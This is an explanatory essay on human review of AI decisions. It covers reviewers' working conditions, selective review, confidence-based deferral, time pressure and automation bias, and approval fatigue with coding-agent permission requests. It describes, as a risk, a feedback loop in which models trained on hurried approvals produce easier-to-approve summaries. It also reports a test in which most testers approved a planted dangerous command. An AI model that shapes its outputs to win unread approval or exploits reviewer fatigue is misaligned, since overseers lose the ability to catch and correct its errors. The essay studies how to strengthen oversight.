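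The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, to understand the AI's strengths and how it reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other reviewers. Some also wanted to discuss cases with the AI as they would with a colleague, which the researchers warn could increase bias. Their mock-ups included confidence scores, so that they could start where confidence was lowest, filters for borderline cases, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only a button to finish the whole task.

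Faas and colleagues matched these requests to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, autonomy and connection to others, and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 points for designers to consider. Two concern stimulation (varied skills and a meaningful contribution), three concern mastery (understanding the AI, understanding one's role, and getting feedback), and two concern autonomy (when and how to review). Three concern the reviewer's connection to colleagues, the people affected and the AI. The last two concern avoiding overload and avoiding conflicts between the reviewer's tasks and the AI's.

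The study recorded how people felt, not how many grading errors they found, so a job can have all these features and still produce poor review. Looking only for students who failed unfairly is satisfying, but it misses every student who passed unfairly. The answers that are most fun to check are not necessarily the ones the AI got wrong. Dropping the accept button may suit someone supervising a whole grading system, but it would not suit a benefits referee, because the ICO expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data for each person.

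Faas and colleagues say a key limitation is that the task had "no direct time pressure". Time was still short, since 82 answers in 20 minutes leaves less than 15 seconds for each, too little to grade them all properly. But no one was counting how many they graded, and participants were told to try out approaches, not to finish. Reviewers with a daily quota might be much more likely to ask for more time than for a Board of Shame.

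An overlapping team later tried some of these ideas in a real job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and give feedback on how it behaved. After about two months, the researchers added ways to filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and message students. They also rewrote the AI's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

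Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them created "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor. But the work stayed repetitive, and the tutors still doubted that their feedback did any good. Their doubt was reasonable, since the feedback reached the AI only once all term. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for poor work design, and that such design is itself a way for oversight to fail. However, the study was small and the workload light, with eight tutors reading five conversations a week, and it too measured experience instead of errors caught.

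### Contracts, time and freedom from reprisal

The EDPS begins its advice with employment, calling stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours the basis for effective oversight. It then says reviewers need enough time for the kind of decision under review and an organisation that takes oversight seriously, so that they can override the system without fearing open or unspoken consequences. It turns to explanations and interface design later. This order makes sense because contractors who expect to lose their contracts for overriding the system will get little use from a well-designed override button.

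The EDPS's main example of bad conditions is content moderation. Large technology companies often hand this work to subcontractors, whose staff see violent and abusive material, often without counselling. The EDPS argues that this harms both the moderators and the quality of moderation. The harm to moderators is easier to establish. Showing the effect on quality would require comparing the errors of moderators on secure and insecure contracts, and the EDPS cites no such comparison. Insecure work could still plausibly affect review. Workers whose contract renewal depends on how much they review have a reason to accept the software's decisions quickly, and those who leave after a few months may not learn which mistakes the software tends to make.

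Freedom from reprisal also depends on what happens after an accident. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts, not only why the controller did not stop the failure. Even with good working conditions, the EDPS would reject some systems outright, such as software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions.

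The difficulty is that employers have to pay for better working conditions. Fully checking the 300 outputs a day in the earlier example would take 30 hours, which means five reviewers with six hours each instead of one. An organisation that bought the AI to save on salaries has little reason to hire the extra people unless a regulator, a court or a costly mistake gives it one. The view is therefore much better at explaining what employers could do about poor review than why they would do it.

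### AI agents and the loss of skill

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers focus on the agent and neglect the person who has to supervise it. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and its developers judge it mainly on speed, accuracy and throughput. The user is usually also the overseer, and has to judge whether each step is safe while wanting the task finished. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue. Companies tell users to double-check the results but give them few ways to do so.

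Their more ambitious claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand over a task get less practice at it and eventually can't judge whether the machine has done it well. In one study they cite, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the claim is right, an employer can't set up a good review job and leave it alone, because the reviewer will get worse at it.

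Some of the evidence is only loosely related to review. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task was writing rather than checking. Other support comes from blog posts and online comments by frustrated users. People quite plausibly lose skills they stop using, but it is less clear that reviewing causes the loss, and the risk must vary between jobs. A Nevada referee still hears the witnesses and so keeps practising much of the work, while a developer who only approves an agent's code does not.

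They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a fluent plan without reading it, training treats the approval as a sign of success. Later versions could then produce confident, simplified summaries that are even easier to approve, which would make review harder even for alert reviewers.

They propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could ask users for their own view before showing the agent's, let the agent act freely within set limits, and group related actions so that people can judge them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They could also avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from approval. Deliberately planted errors would show when a reviewer's attention had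 slipped, and missing one could trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use it as another performance measure.

One objection is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Proponents of this view reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not rule adaptation out. Proponents also have not tested whether their remedies, separately or together, keep reviewers' skills from declining.

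### The limits of attention

The main objection to this view is that people may be bad at reviewing even under good working conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, which people do poorly because they cannot stay vigilant. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance may make this worse, but removing them does not fix the problem. If an AI system is wrong once in a thousand outputs, even a rested and well-paid reviewer must read an average of 999 correct outputs for every error.

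This objection is stronger for agents and self-driving cars than for benefit appeals. Someone who watches an agent's log scroll past is monitoring, whereas someone who reads a claimant's file and forms a view is working actively. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode many of an algorithm's errors were also working actively, because they were making decisions about families.

Employers can also make monitoring more active. Airport security uses a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert. Adding a second reviewer, however, can backfire. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take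 responsibility because it was shared.

The view becomes hard to disprove if dull work counts as a bad working condition. Sterz and colleagues treat mind-wandering during tedious work as a loss of self-control, so by their definition a reviewer who misses errors through boredom did not meet all four conditions. A supporter could explain away any failure this way. To make the view testable, supporters would have to define good conditions in advance, for example ten minutes per case, regular breaks, no output target and written protection for overrides, and then see how well people review.

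A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to those conditions or to ordinary ones, and give both groups the same tool and the same cases, with seeded errors about as rare as real ones. It would have to last for months, since boredom and loss of skill take time to develop. A lasting gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, would be strong evidence for the view. Little change in sensitivity, or a gain that faded after a few weeks, would count against it. A higher catch rate alone would not settle the question, because reviewers who no longer fear reprisals may reject more outputs, both right and wrong.

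## The view that people should review fewer AI decisions

A reviewer who gets 300 outputs a day and has time to check 60 of them properly needs either four more colleagues or fewer cases. Some people argue for fewer cases. The moderate version of their view is that an organisation should let most outputs take effect unread and have reviewers check those most likely to be wrong or to do harm. This requires evidence that someone can identify those outputs. The strong version is that an organisation should remove the reviewer wherever review makes the results worse, which requires evidence that reviewers spoil good outputs.

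### Selective review

Selective review means sending only some AI outputs to a person. A deployer could set it up in four steps:

1. Score every output by how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, or both. The score might come from the AI's stated confidence, a separate model, or a simple rule, such as treating every refusal of benefits as high-risk.
2. Set a threshold. Outputs on the risky side go to a reviewer, and the rest take effect without one.
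3. Draw a random sample from the outputs that would otherwise go unread, and check those fully too.
4. Use the sample to estimate how many errors are getting past, and adjust the score or the threshold.

Some systems need two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes software that accepts cases with very high scores, rejects those with very low scores, and sends the middle to people. In the paper's simulations, extra review eventually brought very little benefit. This makes sense because widening the middle band adds cases the software was already getting right.

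In the example, 15 of the 300 daily outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who fully checks 60 files at random finds three of the errors on average. If a score ranked the files by risk, and the riskiest fifth contained 60% of the errors, the reviewer could find nine with the same 60 checks, without working faster or longer. The other six errors would still go unread each day.

The random sample reduces this gain slightly. If the reviewer spends 50 checks on the riskiest files and 10 on a random sample of the other 250, and the errors are spread evenly within the top fifth, the 50 checks find 7.5 errors a day and the sample finds 0.3, about one fewer in total than before. After 20 working days, the deployer has 200 sampled files, of which about six, or 3%, should be wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%. A month of sampling would therefore reveal a score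 that had failed badly, but not one that had become slightly worse.

The people who check the sample also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one human label per output generally can't establish an AI's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the labellers are. Suppose 3% of the unread outputs are wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct outputs. The auditor would report about 7% as wrong, more than twice the true figure. A deployer that knows the auditor's catch rate H and false alarm rate F can calculate the true error rate as (reported rate − F) / (H − F). To estimate H and F, it needs some cases that several people have checked or an expert has settled.

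### Equal accuracy, unequal review

How much review an AI system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, treated verdicts above a confidence threshold as accepted and the rest as sent to a clinician. They set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half.

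On the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the test cases (147) and Sonnet 5 only 29.6% (111). Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The less confident half of its verdicts contained about 70% of its errors, against about 62% for GPT-5.4.

These figures come from the formula R = c × a + (1 − c) × h, where R is the overall reliability, c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is how often those verdicts are right, and h is how often reviewers resolve their cases correctly. Chatrath and colleagues measured c and a but assumed that h was 90%, because no clinician reviewed the cases. They aimed for 81% when setting the thresholds, to leave a margin for chance. On the same assumptions, a deployer that picked cases for review at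 random would have had to review nearly half of them with either agent, so the confidence scores saved a useful amount of work.

Human review fell much less at stricter accuracy targets. At 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of cases, and none could exceed 90% accuracy because the reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate. That assumption is generous if reviewers are hurried or receive unusually hard cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculated how far reviewer accuracy could fall before an arrangement missed the 76% target. The minimum was 80.5% for GPT-5.4's arrangement and 67.7% for Sonnet 5's. A deployer could test whether its own reviewers meet such a minimum at the pace it plans to set.

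Comparing models at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. No threshold on Qwen's scores came close to the target, so the nearest usable one sent far more cases to people than necessary.

### An experiment with real reviewers

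Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective review on people paid for accuracy. In an online experiment, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true. Participants got 62% right when the estimate was 50%, meaning complete uncertainty. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

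The researchers then tried several ways of dividing the work with new participants.

| Who decided | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | about 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat both full review and full automation, which is good evidence for the moderate version of this view. But the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added just 0.2 points, so a deployer in a similar position could hide the AI's answer and have reviewers form their own judgement with almost no loss of accuracy. However, fact-checking short statements is much simpler than judging a benefits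 appeal, and the participants were members of the public, not trained staff.

### More output than people can read

Another argument for reviewing less is that reviewers can't read everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies can add AI agents by buying more computing power, but the human capacity to check them grows slowly, so the share of agents' work that people can verify falls towards zero.

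Improving the AI might not help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. In the running example, the same changes would mean 900 outputs a day and 22.5 errors instead of 15, while the reviewer could still fully check only 60 outputs. Inspectors also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so more accurate output can be harder to review.

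Coding agents already produce a large amount of work for people to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests, or proposed code changes, each week. The figure does not show how carefully anyone reads them. If each took half an hour to read, 1,300 would take 650 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 16 people. A large company could afford that, so the argument for reviewing fewer decisions depends on agents' output continuing to grow.

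This view also fits some kinds of work better than others. A company can tell its agents to write ten times as much code, but the number of unemployment appeals in Nevada depends mainly on how many people lose their claims and object. An agency with a steady caseload could have a person consider every appeal if it paid for the staff. Even a company with many agents can choose to slow them down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends that deployers set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when work exceeds it, delay the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

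The deployer could also have a second AI check the first. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that two systems with the same weaknesses will miss the same errors, so the share of work that appears verified can stay the same while mistakes increase. If a person remains accountable for the result, someone must also check the second AI, and that person has limited time too.

When people do review agents' work, the timing matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person who checked only the final result would have been too late to prevent the failure. The study covered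 only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms earlier checks would cause.

Giving the reviewer a list of everything the agent did has a drawback too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which designs that focused on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much.

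### When people make the result worse

The evidence for the strong version of this view comes mainly from experiments in which people using AI did worse than the AI alone. The most striking is a randomised trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks from their professions, either unaided or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and participants' pay doubled if they scored 5 or more. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had answers produced by the models alone graded.

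People working alone averaged 3.52 on these tasks, while the best models alone scored above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, however good the model was. They improved the work of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but their work with the strongest models was much worse than what those models produced alone. Merali concludes that participants pulled good answers back towards their own level.

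This result is a reason for caution about putting people in charge of work that an AI does better, but the study did not quite test review. Participants used a chatbot to do a task, rather than being given a finished answer to accept, change or reject. Some may never have asked the model for a complete answer, in which case they had none to make worse. Merali suggests that people aimed for a fixed standard instead of the best possible work, but their average grade was too low to earn the bonus, so they had good reason to aim higher. They also had a reason to finish quickly, because the base pay was the same however long a task took. A better test would give reviewers the strong models' answers and compare the grades before and after their changes.

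*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an older and broader source, also supports this view. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, it did 0.46 better than the people alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

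In one of these experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

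These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their averages are weak evidence of how often today's AI outperforms people. They also may not have given participants enough chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers had been correct. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in the studies with feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers, but the evidence was tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. If feedback does help, real reviewers could learn when to overrule the AI. Many would need their employer to arrange the feedback, because a benefits officer who refuses a payment, for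 example, may never find out whether the refusal was right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that a reviewer who has any independent information, and combines it perfectly with the AI's evidence, can always improve on the AI. But if reviewers treat the AI's evidence as new when it largely repeats what they already know, an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone than with a reviewer. Where the overlap is severe, the AI only has to be better than the person for this to happen.

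Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that some work may be close to that point. They estimated how their fact-checking system would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than that of the AI alone. This is the best support for the strong version because people had previously helped in the same system. However, the estimate covers only average accuracy on one task. The experiments did not test whether reviewers prevent a few disastrous errors, which could make them worth keeping even if they slightly lower average accuracy.

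### Confident mistakes

Selective review works badly if the AI is confident when it is wrong. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and whatever confidence threshold they chose, the researchers could meet their target only by sending every case to a person. Other signals of uncertainty can fail too. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) reports that the length of a model's reasoning was useful for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but not for OpenAI's o3. A deployer can train a separate model to choose which cases people review, but Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, warn that a poorly fitted one can undermine the whole system.

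The assumption that 60% of errors fall in the riskiest fifth is therefore optimistic for a system that relies on stated confidence. If scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a signal as good as Sonnet 5's would put about 41% of the errors in that fifth, and one as good as GPT-5.4's about 31%. The 60 checks would then cover about six of the 15 errors with the first signal and about five with the second, compared with three under random selection and nine under the 60% assumption.

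Supporters can point to the random sample, which will reveal common mistakes that the AI makes confidently but can miss rare ones for years. Suppose that each month the score leaves 5,000 files unflagged, one of them contains a disastrous error, and the reviewer samples 200. The sample will catch such an error about once every 25 months. The deployer should therefore send cases with severe possible consequences to a person however confident the AI is. It should also keep a record of every output that took effect unread, as *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes, so that auditors can check earlier outputs when they discover a new kind of mistake.

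### What people are owed

Accuracy may not be the only reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may feel entitled to have a person consider their case, even if the AI is usually right, and the law sometimes gives them that right. Under selective review, no person would consider most cases. Reviewing a random sample protects the system's overall accuracy, but doesn't help claimants whose cases aren't in the sample.

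One reply is that a reviewer who signs off in a hurry doesn't consider the case either. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each of 300 files could use the same time to consider 60 of them properly. But this is a weak answer to the other 240 people, who would get no review. A better answer is to choose cases by what is at stake for the person. An agency could let the AI grant claims without review and have an employee consider every proposed refusal. Nobody would be refused a benefit without a human decision, although the agency would have to accept some wrongly granted claims. Whether this saves much time depends on how many claims the AI would refuse.

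If every case must have a human decision, the organisation may have to accept lower accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best design that left every decision to people was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best design with some automation. Some people would accept that loss in order to be heard, but it means that others get the wrong answer.

### A queue of hard cases

Selective review also gives reviewers a higher share of files with errors, which should make it easier to stay alert. In the running example, 15% of the files in the riskiest fifth are wrong, compared with 5% of all files. But difficult files take longer to check. If a full check takes eight minutes instead of six, the reviewer can do only 45 a day. A reviewer who keeps the old pace will miss the extra errors.

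Reviewers' capacity also varies over time. Conklin and colleagues criticise selective review for assuming that capacity stays constant, and propose sending people fewer low-value cases when they are busy. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who monitors security alerts alongside other duties. They would estimate the sailor's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. Nobody has yet tested whether these data predict how well the sailor reviews alerts. An office could use simpler signs, such as the length of the queue, but if it raises the threshold for review every time the queue grows, its staffing will determine how much it reviews.

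Reviewers who see only exceptions may also forget what an ordinary case looks like. They need that knowledge to recognise exceptions and to take over if the AI fails. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. The random sample also helps, because most of its files are routine. With 10 sampled files a day, a reviewer would see about 200 ordinary cases a month, provided the employer does not cut the sample when work piles up.

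## What time limits and heavy workloads do to reviewers' judgement

People who blame poor review on working conditions predict that hurried reviewers will miss more errors and that more time will help. Most tests of these predictions are short online experiments. The evidence that hurry harms review is stronger than the evidence that extra time improves it.

A heavy workload can affect judgement in at least four ways. Reviewers may have a deadline on each case, handle many cases in a row, look for errors that rarely occur, or have other duties at the same time. A benefits officer with 300 files a day might face all four, but the remedies differ. A longer deadline, for example, does little for someone who has stopped expecting to find errors.

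### A deadline on each case

A deadline limits how much of a case the reviewer can examine, which lowers sensitivity. It can also change the criterion for objecting, because a reviewer who runs out of time must still act on the case, and accepting the AI's answer is usually quickest. Psychologists describe the AI's answer as an anchor. People start from it and move away as they think, so they stay close to it if they stop early.

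Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of time limits on 47 online workers, who used facts such as absences and past failures to predict whether students would pass a course. After 15 practice cases, in which the AI was right 85% of the time, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction shown. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

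Participants disagreed with about 10% of the AI's other predictions at every time limit, so the extra seconds seem to have made them better at spotting errors, not just more willing to object. But each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the estimated benefit was imprecise, between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

A larger experiment also found that hurried people follow more bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Half the participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could continue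 after it ran out. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation at the start, those with the countdown averaged 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 for those without it, and followed 59% of the wrong or inferior recommendations, compared with 41%.

The accuracy of people who had the AI hardly changed, at 74% with the countdown and 77% without it. Among people who had no AI, accuracy was 51% with the countdown and 66% without. The AI made up for most of the lost time because its advice was usually good. An employer who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the countdown had done almost no harm, although people had become much worse at resisting the AI's mistakes.

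#### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts show some of the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells.

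Reviewers abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. Nineteen of these reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it. The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

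Neither half of that conclusion is secure. With 280 estimates in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real increase of four percentage points in the frequency. The difference in severity is based on 38 estimates that varied widely, and could be due to chance. The 7% is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often bad advice misled experts when the AI gave it. On the other hand, some experts whose first estimate was close to 25% would probably have crossed that threshold on a second look without any AI.

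The evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight is firmer. The researchers measured reliance as |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), where I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. The result is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its answer. In the extended analysis in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

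In a model that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 without the countdown. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. If an expert had first said 20% and the AI said 40%, this shift would raise the final estimate by only about 1.4 percentage points (ignoring the model's constant term), which would rarely matter except near a threshold. More experienced staff relied on the AI less, which protects them from its mistakes but could also lead them to reject good advice.

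#### Developers with one hour

In a more recent experiment with longer tasks, *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers used screen and keyboard recordings to estimate the share of steps that AI saved each developer. If someone took n steps and would have needed m without AI, the score is (m − n) / m. The score averaged 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. Yet the two groups reported almost the same mental load, so asking staff whether they feel overloaded may not reveal that they are handing over more of the work to AI.

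Developers who handed more of the work to the AI also tended to do worse on ten questions about how their own application worked. People who don't understand a program are probably worse at checking it, but the experiment did not measure how many errors the developers caught. It is also weak independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues treated that effect as already known and used the result to show that their reliance score worked.

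#### When hurry reduces reliance

Other research suggests that time pressure can instead make people rely less on automated aids. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on an automated aid less when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which participants answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less.

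These results are consistent with each other if reviewers in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least effort. Someone who has already recorded a view would keep it, while a Nevada referee with a finished ruling on the screen would sign it. Time pressure could therefore produce too much agreement with the AI in one office and too little in another, depending on what happens if the reviewer does nothing more.

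### Whether more time repairs review

If short deadlines harm review, giving reviewers more time where the AI is most likely to be wrong might help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 479 people. They used the same student predictions, but gave participants three facts that the AI lacked. Some groups had the same time for every case or randomly assigned times. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these groups also saw whether the confidence was high or low.

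| Group | Seconds per case | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The extra time barely helped unless people could also see that the AI was unsure. Even then, when the AI was both unsure and wrong, they did much worse than people who had never seen its prediction. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the confidence label alone, because no group saw the label with equal time for every case. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

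An unexpected drawback was that people who had more time only on the uncertain cases agreed with the AI's confident predictions less often than the equal-time group (84% against 88%), including when those predictions were right. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending longer on the AI's weakest cases made it look worse than it was. An employer who gives reviewers more time for uncertain cases should probably tell them why.

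People may also keep hurrying after a deadline is lifted. In another of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the countdown on in alternate blocks. Those who saw the AI's recommendations before answering followed 56% of the poor ones with the countdown and 51% without it, a difference that chance could explain. People who had worked under the countdown kept working at much the same speed after it disappeared. An agency that relaxes its daily quota might therefore see no immediate improvement, although a 20-minute experiment can't show how long such habits last.

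#### "Looks Fine to Me"

People also miss errors when nobody is hurrying them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when time was short or the task seemed unimportant. One said of rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." The interviews don't show how many errors people miss as a result of checking less.

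The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent and no countdown. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

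Five more minutes would not necessarily have saved the other tasks, because tasks also take longer when someone finds a defect and has to fix it. Judging by what they did, many people probably needed a better check rather than a longer one. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested for a problem the code did not have, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

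They also had little sense of when they needed to keep looking. In 79% of the missed cases where they rated their confidence that the code was right, they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Practice may account for some of that improvement, but the result suggests that reviewers can benefit from finding out what they missed, which they will not learn from extra time alone.

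### Many cases in a row

Reviewers who see many similar cases in a row can become less attentive and start approving out of habit. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading will miss even an obviously dangerous command. The best data on this come from coding agents, because many of them ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove fatigue, since most commands are safe and a careful user should approve them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object to some things. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a routine command gives them little to have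 an opinion about.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session with the agent, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A reviewer with 300 outputs in a six-hour day would reach the fiftieth after an hour, although a permission request takes much less reading than a benefits file.

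Fatigue explains at most part of this failure, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The later decline may partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The software blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still misses 11%.

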